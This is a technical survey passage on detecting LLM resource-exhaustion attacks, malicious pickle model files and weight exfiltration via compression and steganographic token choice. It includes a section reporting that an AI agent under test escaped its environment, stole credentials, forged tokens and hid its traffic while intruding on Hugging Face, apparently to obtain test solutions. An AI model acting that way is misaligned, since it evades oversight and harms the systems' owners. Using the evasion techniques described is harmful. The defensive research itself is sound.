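The wait for the first token is a good measure of harm but a poor guide to the attacker, because the requests that wait longest are often the victims' and may be very small. Queue length and cache occupancy describe the whole server, and both also rise at busy times, so a full cache looks most normal then. In a test with realistic traffic, Wang and colleagues found that their attack cost 40% less at such times, because ordinary users had already filled part of the cache.

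The time between tokens also grows roughly linearly with the amount stored in the cache, because the GPU has to read the stored keys and values to produce each new token. The delay affects everyone on the machine, so it doesn't show which request caused it either.

A better clue is how much memory each request holds and for how long. If a request starts with m tokens and writes n more at a steady r tokens a second, it occupies

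mn / r + n² / (2r)

token-seconds of cache. For a short prompt, an answer ten times as long takes up about a hundred times as many token-seconds. Adding these up for each account would also reveal a customer who sends many moderately long requests, unless the customer spreads them over several accounts.

Energy is harder to assign to a request because NVML's readings cover the whole batch. If the operator splits the energy among requests by token count, each request's share gives no information beyond its token count.

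Many attacks turn a short request into a very long answer, so the ratio of output tokens to input tokens seems useful for detecting them. It can be misleading when the attack is hidden in a long document, because the document's tokens lower the ratio.

### A long task and an attack of equal cost

Kumar and colleagues found that three models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave a model an encyclopedia article and asked when the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 tokens to explain that nobody has landed there, but 10,624 when the researchers hid a problem in the article.

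Suppose a student's olympiad problem also takes 10,624 tokens on the same server. At 50 tokens a second, both requests run for about three and a half minutes. With the cache in the earlier example, each output fills about 1.6 GB by the end, and the two requests should use similar amounts of energy. Any rule based on these readings alone must therefore flag both requests or neither.

A detector that used the ratio of output to input tokens would do worse, because it would flag the student's request before the attack. If the olympiad problem is 150 tokens long and the article 5,000, the student's request produces about 71 output tokens per input token, while the attack produces only about two.

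The Mars question stands out if the operator knows that it should take about 384 tokens. However, knowing this requires estimating how difficult each question is, as well as measuring the resources it uses. Flagging the question also doesn't identify the attacker. The person who asked it did nothing wrong, and blocking their account would punish the victim.

### Limits, percentile thresholds and learned detectors

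A hard limit on each request restricts the damage without requiring the defender to judge intent. Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much time or energy natural inputs use, then stopping any request that exceeds a fixed cut-off. For shared servers, Wang and colleagues discuss caps on output length and quotas on each customer's cache memory. The quota has to cover all of a customer's accounts, because an attacker could otherwise get around it by opening more accounts. Letting small requests go ahead of large ones also helps, but can leave people with long documents waiting indefinitely.

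A percentile threshold uses the same idea, but the operator chooses the false-positive rate in advance. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Loop*, examined a collection of real chatbot conversations. They found that 78% of responses were at most about 400 tokens long and over 99.7% were shorter than 2,000, so a limit of 2,000 tokens would have interrupted fewer than three in a thousand.

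This rate holds only while use stays the same. The same limit would stop most of the olympiad solutions that Kumar and colleagues measured. They found that newer reasoning models can use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as older ones, so an operator would need to set new thresholds whenever the model changes.

Filters that inspect the text before the model runs avoid the computation needed to generate an answer. *PD³F* (2025) lists a perplexity filter, which looks for improbable text, as effective against two of three attacks. Wang and colleagues note that their plain-text prompts would pass such a filter because the prompts read like ordinary writing.

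Since 2025, researchers appear to have published false-positive rates for only a few detectors of these attacks. The table below gives results from Yu and colleagues, who tested single responses, and Zhang and colleagues, who tested agents.

| Rule | Harmless cases flagged or stopped | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for repetitive output (Yu and colleagues) | 2.59% on average, from 0 to 5.2% depending on the model | Caught 83% on average, from 50 to 100% |
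| Limit on growth of the prompt (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 of 1,050 runs, or 0.19% | Acted first against 40 of 41 recorded attacks |
| Ceiling of 20,000 tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 of 1,050 runs | Stopped all six attack types, but later |
| At most five tool steps in a row (Zhang and colleagues) | 60 of 60 long tasks | Tested only together with other limits |

Yu and colleagues' classifier checks for loops in the model's output. After about 400 tokens, it measures how similar the model's internal activations are across tokens in the same text. The similarity exceeds 0.95 in repetitive output and stays around 0.85 otherwise. Each check takes only 0.36 milliseconds, but the operator needs access to the activations.

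If one request in a thousand were an attack, the classifier's average rates imply that about 3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks. Some false alarms would do little harm, since few users want the same paragraph repeatedly. The classifier would probably miss attacks that make a model work through a hidden problem, because that reasoning need not be repetitive.

Zhang and colleagues' growth rule compares each prompt an agent sends with the one before. It raises an alarm if the prompt has grown by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first prompt. A version adjusted after the test flagged none of the 1,050 harmless runs and stopped attacks after 5% of their cost on average, compared with 26% for the fixed ceiling. The harmless runs came from five passes through 210 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 1,050 different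 tasks would.

The results for long tasks suggest that the 0.19% is unreliable. The limit of five tool steps interrupted every harmless task that needed eight to twelve. In another test, only 13 of 24 legitimate tasks succeeded with a fixed budget of $0.10 per task. When the budget could rise to $0.16 as the host software confirmed that the agent had reached milestones, 22 succeeded, and the average cost rose only from $0.099 to $0.113.

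This approach checks whether a request's resource use is producing results, rather than trying to judge intent. It works for tasks with steps that software can check, but a single question to a chatbot usually has no such steps. In the Mars example, software has nothing to check until the answer arrives, when the model has already used the 10,624 tokens.

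## System calls of malicious model files and compromised model servers

Code hidden in a malicious model file may use little time, energy or memory, since it can steal a password file in milliseconds. But it has to make system calls to do this, and a record of those calls can show what it did if the monitor can pick them out from thousands of harmless ones.

### Why loading a model can run code

A saved model contains weights and instructions for rebuilding the objects that hold them. PyTorch, the framework behind most public models, usually stores these instructions in pickle, Python's general format for saved objects. A pickle is a small program. One instruction looks up a Python function by name, others supply the arguments, and REDUCE calls the function. In an ordinary model, these calls rebuild the arrays, but a pickle can call any function that Python can import, including one that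 runs shell commands.

*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes a public model with "gpt2" in its name. Its pickle calls eval, a function that runs text as code. That code downloads more code from a public text-sharing site, runs it, and returns an empty dictionary, probably so that the loader receives the type of object it expects.

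Some formats, such as SafeTensors, hold only weights and avoid this problem. TensorFlow's SavedModel format does not use pickle, but it stores a graph of operations, and some legitimate operations can read files or contact other machines. An attacker can combine these operations to steal data when somebody runs the model. A pickle can also delay its payload by returning an object that does harm only when the program calls it.

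### Lists of forbidden functions

Model-sharing sites, known as hubs, check uploads with static scanners, which read a file without running it. Many of these scanners look for functions on a denylist, such as eval and os.system, but many other functions can also run code or commands. Python's timeit.timeit, which measures how long code takes, runs whatever code it receives, and NumPy and pandas contain helper functions that run commands.

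Nambiar and colleagues inserted 20 payloads that ran through little-known packages from Python's public package index into 1,000 harmless models. Two widely used scanners, PickleScan and ModelScan, each caught only 44 of these models, though both caught all 1,000 models that carried payloads copied from known malicious files. They also uploaded five known malicious models to VirusTotal, and none of its 64 antivirus scanners flagged any of them.

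A scanner also has to be able to open a file to find a payload in it. Ali and Case put a payload into five compressed versions of Joblib, a format common for smaller models, and none of the four static scanners they tested found it in any version.

Adding functions to the list of forbidden functions causes false alarms, because the same function can be harmless or malicious depending on its arguments. PickleScan and ModelScan each flagged 16 of 252 harmless files because they forbid getattr, which reads an attribute of an object. When Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 public models, the scanners together flagged 565, of which only 8 were malicious.

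Nambiar and colleagues found no false alarms from PickleScan or ModelScan on 2,025 harmless models. However, they had excluded models that the model hub Hugging Face had already flagged. Hugging Face uses PickleScan itself, so this exclusion may have removed some of PickleScan's false alarms before the test.

Other static methods examine more than function names. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes MalHug, which traces data through suspicious code and searches for known malicious patterns. It analysed 705,991 models on Hugging Face and, according to Ali and Case, found 91 malicious ones. PickleBall (2025) instead lists the functions that each type of model needs and blocks everything else. It blocked all 84 malicious files in its own test collection, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

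### What a trace contains

On Linux, the strace program writes one line for each system call, with the process ID, the call's name, its arguments and its result. In an example from Nambiar and colleagues, process 22928 calls execve, which starts a program. The arguments show that the program is cat, which prints files, and that it is run on a file of credentials for Amazon's cloud.

Most lines in a trace are routine. Before PyTorch can load a model, Python has to find and read its modules, the system has to link shared libraries, and the GPU software has to inspect the hardware. Each step opens or checks many files.

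Harmless calls can also look suspicious. One ordinary model in the team's examples opened a socket, the starting point for a network connection, and attached it to the machine's own internal address. It was probably checking whether the machine supported a newer internet protocol, and the call did not contact any other machine. A tracer that treats every new socket as suspicious still flagged the model.

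System call arguments can resolve such cases, but only if the monitor records enough of them. The downloader with "gpt2" in its name contacted 169.254.169.254 on port 53. On Google's cloud, where the researchers ran their tests, this is an ordinary DNS lookup. A program that contacts the same address on another port can obtain the machine's cloud credentials.

### How ModelShield traces a payload

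Ali and Case's detector, ModelShield, loads each model in a sandbox, runs it and looks for harmful sequences of calls. It first identifies which of 36 supported formats the file uses, then generates a suitable input, such as a random picture for an image model. Running the model can trigger payloads that wait until then to act.

ModelShield then replaces the framework's loading and running functions with wrappers that also store a label in a kernel table. The label contains an identifier and the current phase (loading or running). The table indexes each label by the number of the current thread (a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside others). When the thread makes a system call, an eBPF program uses the thread's number to find the label and adds it to the record of that call.

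The eBPF program also fills in details missing from the calls. A read call identifies its file only by a descriptor, a number returned by the earlier call that opened the file, so ModelShield records which path belongs to each descriptor. A connection call contains only a pointer to the destination address, so ModelShield copies the address from the calling process's memory.

A payload that starts a shell moves its activity to a new process, which has no label yet. ModelShield therefore copies the parent's label whenever a process creates another process or thread. Python also reuses pooled threads for unrelated tasks, so an old label could connect a new task to the wrong operation. ModelShield intercepts each task before it reaches the pool and writes a new label. It also tracks which process created which, so it can assign calls that it recorded before a label arrived.

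Copying the labels let Ali and Case follow the reverse shell mentioned earlier through four processes, from the function that loaded the model to the one that contacted the attacker's machine.

However, the labels probably remove less noise than the researchers suggest. A framework reads its own libraries while the loading function runs, often on the same thread, so those calls get the same label as the payload's. If ModelShield cannot find a label for a call, it eventually assigns the call to the model under test. The labels distinguish loading from running and identify the operation in progress, but ModelShield must rely mostly on its final stage to separate the payload's calls from the framework's.

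That stage compares the calls with 195 patterns in eight classes, including data theft, remote control, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining. A pattern is an ordered list of steps, some of them optional. ModelShield tracks all the patterns at once and moves to the next step in a pattern when a matching call occurs. The work grows in proportion to the number of calls times the number of patterns. Ransomware opens, reads and overwrites one file after another, so ModelShield detects it by looking for a repeating cycle instead of a list of fixed length.

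### A stolen key as a sequence of calls

Suppose a payload steals a private SSH key, a 2,600-byte file that lets its owner log in to other machines. The payload converts the key to Base64, a text encoding that makes data about a third longer.

| System call | What the payload does | What ModelShield checks |
|---|---|---|
| openat | Opens the key file for reading and receives descriptor 5 | The path belongs to a known type of credential file |
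| read | Reads 2,600 bytes from descriptor 5 | The descriptor belongs to the same file |
| socket | Creates a socket with descriptor 6 | Nothing, because this step is optional |
| connect | Connects descriptor 6 to the attacker's machine | The address is outside the sandbox |
| sendto | Sends 3,468 bytes through descriptor 6 | The socket is the same and the size is plausible |

The size check helps to distinguish this theft from an unrelated file read and network connection. A model might read a system file to look up an address and later open a connection to download weights, which would produce similar calls in the same order. ModelShield uses the number of bytes each call actually transferred, and allows for Base64, encodings that double the length, and the extra text that web protocols add.

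An attacker who knows this rule could compress the key or send it in several pieces so that the sizes no longer match. Other patterns might still catch the payload, since some require little more than an outbound connection. Ali and Case do not report testing the patterns against an attacker who changes a payload's behaviour to avoid them.

### ModelShield's results

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on the PickleBall collection.

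| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield had no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. One of these contained no payload and had the wrong label in the collection. Five needed packages that the sandbox lacked, and ModelShield caught all five once the researchers installed the packages. Four were written for Windows, but the sandbox ran Linux. Another four failed because of programming errors or missing files.

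The remaining 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful. Sixteen only printed text, and four wrote harmless files with names such as YOUAREHACKED.txt. The last three compiled code without running it, opened a debugger, or rebuilt an array in memory. Excluding these 23 and the wrongly labelled file, ModelShield caught 47 of 60 files, or 78%, on its first attempt.

Ali and Case argue that none of the 37 misses was a classification error, because ModelShield observed no harmful pattern in any of them. Their argument depends on what counts as malicious. A file that prints a message when it loads does no damage, but it shows that its author can run code on the victim's machine, so a hub's operators would probably want to remove it.

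Ali and Case also used GPT-5.5 to check the recorded calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as harmless. GPT-5.5 flagged one that ran touch, a command that usually just creates an empty file or updates a file's date. Ali and Case confirmed that this model was malicious, added a pattern for it and included it in their total of 41. The original patterns had therefore missed at least one public model whose payload ran in the sandbox.

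Finding no false alarms in 252 harmless files is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1.2%, which would mean about 1,700 false alarms among the 145,000 models that Ali and Case later scanned. They report the 41 confirmed malicious models from that scan but not how many other alarms they had to dismiss.

ModelShield performed best against payloads that hide their method of delivery, catching all 29 published variants in the test. These variants mostly change how the payload is delivered, so its system calls stay recognisable. Fifteen replaced a forbidden function with another, ten used unusual containers or loading methods, and four abused TensorFlow operations. Fickling also caught all 15 function replacements, but no static scanner found more than five of the ten variants with unusual containers or loading methods. Two scanners flagged some of the TensorFlow attacks,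 but they raised the same alarms on harmless models.

All 41 malicious models in the large scan came from Hugging Face, which supplied 105,000 of the 145,000 files. Most look like demonstrations, with names that mention bypassing a scanner, and Ali and Case count only two as real malware. One was the reverse shell, which people downloaded 108 times in three days. It was described as a language model with about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 KB. The other collected information about the machine and sent it to outside addresses.

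Hugging Face's scanners had fully flagged only six of the 41 models. ModelAudit, the best static scanner in the comparison, caught 38, and ModelScan caught 12. These figures don't measure how many malicious models ModelShield missed, because ModelShield had selected the 41. The sample of 10,000 models gives some indication, because ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models that the static scanners had found there. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their payload ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing more. With only eight cases, the true share of such models that ModelShield catches could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths.

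ModelShield's median check took 12.3 seconds, and 90% of its checks took less than 35.5 seconds. The static scanners had medians of 2.5 seconds or less. One copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day. A hub could run ModelShield and static scanners together, since the scanners find payloads that never run in the sandbox.

### Counting calls instead of following them

Casey and colleagues built the earlier tracer, for which 84% of alarms were false. It used strace to watch for individual calls such as connect and execve while a model loaded, and Ali and Case attribute the false alarms to its lack of context. But when Nambiar and colleagues ran the same tracer on 2,025 harmless text-generation models, it flagged none of them.

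These results may not conflict. A tracer that raised no false alarms on 2,025 benign models could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.15%. At that rate, if one model in 3,500 is malicious, as in Ali and Case's scan, about 84% of alarms would be false. The tracer also missed 265 of 2,025 malicious models in the same test.

Nambiar and colleagues built DynaHug to learn what ordinary loading looks like. It records which system calls occur during loading and how often, but ignores their order and arguments. For each task, such as text generation, it trains a separate one-class detector on popular models from Hugging Face. The detector is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ordinary recordings. In one of the versions that the researchers tried, the score of a new recording x has the form

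score(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

The xᵢ are training recordings and the αᵢ are their weights. The constant γ controls how quickly a recording's influence fades with distance, and ρ sets the threshold. A negative score triggers an alarm.

| Task | Harmless models flagged | Real malicious models caught | Models with inserted payloads caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 25 of 25 | 1,986 of 2,000 |
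| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 4 of 4 | 1,985 of 2,000 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 13 of 17 | 1,994 of 2,000 |

These are strong results, but the last column contains less variety than it seems to, because each set of 2,000 models reuses just 84 payloads. The researchers also used some of the same models to choose the detector's settings.

DynaHug flagged all 336 files in the PickleBall collection. Ali and Case explain that they used the text-generation detector on models for other tasks and libraries, which the detector treated as outliers. DynaHug also gave the same score to every model it could load from Ali and Case's large scan, and to a harmless PyTorch model.

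The formula may explain the identical scores. If a recording is far from all the training recordings, every exponential is close to zero, so the score is almost −ρ whatever the model does. A different computer or set of libraries could cause this, and Nambiar and colleagues warn that strace recordings vary with both. The poor result may therefore mainly show that a trained copy of DynaHug does not work on another machine. A fairer test would retrain it on that machine with harmless models for the same tasks.

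DynaHug would still have limits after retraining. It handles only PyTorch files and monitors only the loading phase, so at most five of the 41 malicious models would have run their payload during monitoring. Nineteen of the 41 acted only when somebody used the model.

Adding the order of calls did not clearly improve DynaHug. With pairs of consecutive calls as extra features, it caught all 2,000 text-generation models with inserted payloads, but its false alarms rose from 1 to 33. Harmless programs also produce rare pairs of calls. ModelShield avoids this problem by checking only for sequences that its designers consider harmful, so it cannot detect harmful sequences they did not anticipate.

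### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An unexpected connection is easy to notice in a sandbox, where the model has no other tasks. A live server, however, may read files and contact other machines during normal operation. In July 2026, an intruder at Hugging Face exploited such a server, which processed datasets that users had uploaded.

The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The agent escaped from OpenAI's test environment, took over a code sandbox at another company and attacked Hugging Face from there. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a technical timeline, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

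The agent first used a dataset whose configuration made the processing program read local files. This gave it the program's source code and the secrets stored in its environment. It then inserted code into a template, and the program ran it. (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eleven days before the timeline, describes the first route as a loader that ran remote code.)

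The file theft would have been hard to recognise from system calls, because the ordinary program made them and opening files was its normal work. Only the file paths would have been unusual. The template attack produced more evidence for a monitor to detect if the inserted code started a shell or another program. Elastic, a security software company, recommends watching for programs of this kind that start shells or download tools, read credential files, or contact unusual addresses.

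noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the main events inside Hugging Face's systems and their times.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 19:53 | The agent created a container with access to a server's whole file system, and later spread to eleven servers | Processes |
| 11 July, 21:23 | It joined one of these servers to the company's private network with a stolen key | Network and credentials |
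| 11 July, 22:43 | It used a stolen credential that had administrator rights over several clusters of servers | Credentials |
| 12 July | It reached 181 devices on the private network from its outside sandbox | Network |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Its last recorded action came after the security team had cut its network access | Network |

The agent also found a signing key and used it to make valid login tokens. These tokens would have passed an ordinary check, so the requests would have looked authorised in a log of successful logins, though the actions behind them might still have been unusual.

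The agent's network traffic was just as hard to judge from the destinations alone. It sent commands through public websites and passed messages through datasets on Hugging Face itself. According to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), it also hard-coded an IP address when DNS got in its way, so DNS monitoring would have missed that connection.

The agent was inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days, according to a passage from the timeline that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. According to Hugging Face's disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, the attack was detected earlier that week. This suggests detection on Monday 13 July, after the agent had gained control of several clusters over the weekend.

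Hugging Face's first disclosure credits the discovery to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. But noze reports from the later timeline that several security tools had produced signals during the attack and that neither staff nor software raised their priority, so nobody recognized the full attack in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

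OpenAI took longer to realize that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company found out only when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

A monitor at Hugging Face might not have been able to see all of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators eventually reconstructed. The company recovered many of them from the agent's own logs in the outside sandbox and matched them with records from its servers. Much of the content was also encrypted. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators could identify after reproducing the agent's encryption key.

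Elastic matched its existing detection rules to the published stages of the attack, but did not claim to have run them on Hugging Face's internal records. The comparison therefore cannot show how early the rules would have raised an alarm, or how many ordinary dataset jobs they would have flagged that weekend.

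## Outbound network traffic and the theft of model weights

A stolen key or password takes up a few kilobytes at most, far too little to detect by measuring traffic volume, but the weights of a large language model are much bigger. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. It assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. The weights are therefore as large as a day's answers to 120 million users.

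An attacker who has taken over the model's server remotely still has to send terabytes of weights out through the server's network connection. The defender can measure and limit that traffic.

### How long a theft takes

The time to steal a model, in days, is

T = W / (cE)

where W is the size of the weights after the thief has compressed them, E is the data that can leave for the thief each day, and c is the share of that data the thief can use. On an unguarded server, c is close to 1 and E is whatever the network link can carry. At 10 gigabits a second, 3.6 terabytes would be gone in 48 minutes.

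Brown and colleagues consider a more constrained thief. The provider inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the stolen data in normal-looking answers and collect it through 200,000 fake accounts. These accounts receive 30 kilobytes of text each per day, or 6 gigabytes in total. The thief can hide about five bits in each word, roughly a tenth of the word's size, so c is 0.1. Without compression, T is 3,600 / (0.1 × 6) = 6,000 days, or more than 16 years.

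The table gives the formula's results for the paper's four kinds of service, first without compression and then with the weights compressed to 1/32 of their original size.

| What each user receives per day | Traffic to the thief's accounts per day | Time without compression | Time with weights at 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 306 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
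| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 6.1 TB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 231 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output a server sends affects the risk of weight theft even more than compression does. A provider can reduce this risk by generating images, speech and video on separate machines, so that only text has to leave the server that holds the language model's weights.

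If the defender has a probability p of noticing the thief each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1%, which gives the compressed text-only theft an 83% chance of success. If p were 1%, the chance would be 15%. They offer little evidence for the 0.1% figure, and they acknowledge that their model does not account for a busier thief being easier to notice.

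### How far the weights can shrink

Companies already compress models, often to a quarter of their original size, to run them more cheaply. Those models still have to answer quickly, but a thief can accept a file that needs a lot of repair before it works.

The method in Brown and colleagues splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the number of the closest entry in a shared list. For example, a group of eight 16-bit weights takes 128 bits, but an entry's number in a 256-entry list takes only 8. The group then needs one bit per weight, plus a share of the space for the list. The method compresses the remaining error in the same way and may repeat this several times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model further to repair the damage from compression.

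The researchers tested this on two small Qwen2 models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%. The model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% before compression, 54.9% at 1.15 bits per weight and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. Its repair training used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the original training data. The model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. This model received a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain some of its larger loss.

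The paper describes the 1.15-bit result as sixteenfold compression that doesn't reduce performance, but 16 / 1.15 is about 14. The repaired model also predicted ordinary web text less well, with its average loss rising from 3.28 to 3.69. At a factor of 14, the text-only theft in the table would take about 430 days, instead of 188 days at a factor of 32. A factor of 32 means half a bit per weight, which is less than in any version the team tested on the exam.

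There is even less evidence that a Llama model with 70 billion weights might be compressed by a factor of 160. The researchers measured only the average squared error in its weights, not whether the compressed model could answer questions. Larger networks often have smaller individual weights, which would reduce that error even if compression did just as much damage.

Compression also takes computing time on the compromised server, and the defender might notice the extra load. A thief could keep the load low by compressing the weights a small piece at a time.

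Defenders have had little success making weights harder to compress. Extra training for this purpose increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10%. Brown and colleagues had better results with a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. The watermark survived further training, though they did not test it against deliberate removal. It could help the owner trace a stolen copy to the server it came from, but it cannot stop a theft or raise an alarm during one.

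### Connections and egress limits

A monitor can check where each connection goes, how much data it carries, when it is active and which program opened it. Flow logs cover the first three, and eBPF can add the program. These checks should work better on a model server than on an office computer because the server does one predictable job. It exchanges data with its gateway, its storage and a few management systems, so a connection to an unknown address is suspicious from the first packet. Copying at 10 gigabits a second would also add 750 gigabytes to every ten-minute total in a flow log. (GPU readings might show the weights leaving the chip even earlier.)

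An attacker who controls the serving program can avoid most of these checks by hiding the weights in answers to customers. The traffic then comes from the expected program, goes to the usual gateway, and occurs when customers ask questions. Only the volume might still look unusual, and the attacker can keep it low by sending the weights slowly.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network, regardless of what the data looks like. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security measures. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the company's model weights, and its security systems can block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had compromised much of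 its network would struggle to steal a model's weights before being detected.

In a longer report, Anthropic describes the control as experimental and says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. To set the limits, the company had to learn how data leaves its systems, which it says has improved detection and response.

Neither document gives the limit or the number of false alarms, so outsiders cannot calculate T for a Claude model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of a newer company document, egress limits are still among ten listed controls. The public version hides caveats on six of the ten without identifying the six. The protections are also not meant to stop nation-state attackers who use new methods.

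A provider cannot set the limit below its customers' normal traffic. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, who would together receive 3 terabytes of text a day, almost the size of the model. If the provider allowed 10% more than this for busy days, a thief who could send the spare 300 gigabytes a day to any destination would need 12 days to steal the uncompressed weights, or less than one day if they were compressed by a factor of 14.

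The limit therefore works best with restrictions on where data can go and in what form. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues recommend in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that the server send messages only in response to incoming requests. Greenblatt suggested in 2024 that providers compress these responses, which would let them lower the limit without affecting customers.

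### Hiding weights in the choice of words

With those restrictions in place, the thief has to send the weights out through the model's answers. The server normally picks each token at random, favoring those with higher scores (logits), but a compromised server can choose tokens to encode data. If "great" and "excellent" are about equally likely after "The film was", it can write "great" for a 0 and "excellent" for a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account reads the answer and recovers the bit.

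This technique is called steganography. The accomplice needs to know which words were likely at each point. Some services return the probabilities of the top candidates with each answer. Otherwise, the accomplice could estimate them with a smaller model trained on the large one's answers.

Simple filters, such as a search for long strings of digits or a perplexity filter, catch only careless thieves. A thief who encodes the weights only in choices between likely words passes both.

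The defender's advantage is that the server's random choices are reproducible. Software generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. In a common method called Gumbel-Max sampling, the server adds a random number gᵢ to the logit ℓᵢ of each token i and picks the token with the highest sum. At the usual temperature setting of 1, this is

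prescribed token = the i for which ℓᵢ + gᵢ is largest

The procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. But once the seed is fixed, only one token is correct at each position, so a server that outputs a different token has not followed the procedure.

### Replaying an answer on a trusted server

Rinberg and colleagues use this to check a server's honesty. A trusted system logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate verification server replays a random sample of them with its own copy of the model. It feeds each logged answer through the model in one pass rather than generating it again, because a single different token would change everything after it. This pass gives the logits at every position, to which the server adds the random numbers from the seed to find the token the model should have chosen. It then compares that token with the one the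 customer received. Processing all positions at once is typically several times faster than generating the answer.

The sample can also be small. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, checking about 460 gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them, though a single message may not contain enough evidence to trigger an alarm.

Even an honest server's output will not match the replay perfectly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a GPU adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. The logits therefore vary in their last digits, which can change the winning token only when two tokens are nearly tied. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts, may be more sensitive because a tiny change can send a token to a different part.

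Rinberg and colleagues measured this by sending one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of points, all the answers that had matched so far continued with the same token, and at about 5% they split between two tokens. Answers from a Llama model on the team's own, less noisy hardware split at only 0.2% of points.

### A limit on what can leak

To measure how easily rounding could explain each mismatch, the verification server therefore estimates the probability that an honest server with this seed would have produced the token. It accepts the token if the estimate is above a threshold.

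The estimate was not reliable enough by itself. For one Qwen model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers added a second check on how highly the model had ranked the token before the random numbers came in, which gives three classes:

| Class | Condition | Most a thief could hide in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Rounding could plausibly explain it | log₂ of the number of tokens that would pass |
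| Suspicious | Rounding is an unlikely explanation, but the token is among the model's top choices | 3 bits, if the limit is the top eight |
| Dangerous | Rounding is an unlikely explanation and the token ranks lower | About 16 bits, enough to pick any token in the vocabulary |

A thief who wants to avoid detection has to choose each token from those that would pass. If n tokens would pass, the choice can carry at most log₂ n bits of hidden data. Often only one would pass, so the token can carry none. Adding up these limits over all positions gives the most that the thief could leak, however the weights are encoded.

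The test used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the undetected leak was below 0.5% of the maximum. In an example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a server that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The false-positive rate here is the share of honest tokens that the detector classifies as dangerous. It is reported as below 0.01, or 1%, in the paper's abstract, but as 0.01% in its list of contributions. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of honest 500-token answers, while a rate of 1% would do so in about 99% of them.

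The 200-day estimate also assumes that the thief does not compress the weights. Compressing them by a factor of 14 would cut the time to about two weeks. The comparison with one day assumes that the thief could otherwise fill all outgoing traffic with stolen data. A thief who already hides only five bits in each word, or about four per token, would slow down by a factor of roughly 50 instead of 200. Still, the limit is the most a thief could leak, and a real thief would probably leak less.

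For the replay check to work, the thief must also have no influence over the verification server, the logs must be complete, and nobody on the compromised server can know which answers will be checked. The thief must not control the seeds either, because they could use them to choose words, and every token would still match the replay. Bugs in the serving software can also cause mismatches, so an alarm does not prove theft.

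### Adding up evidence over many answers

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the results for single tokens into a decision. A thief who steals the weights slowly may never produce one very suspicious token, but an alarm that goes off at every odd token will eventually flag an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) addresses this with an e-process, a running measure of evidence.

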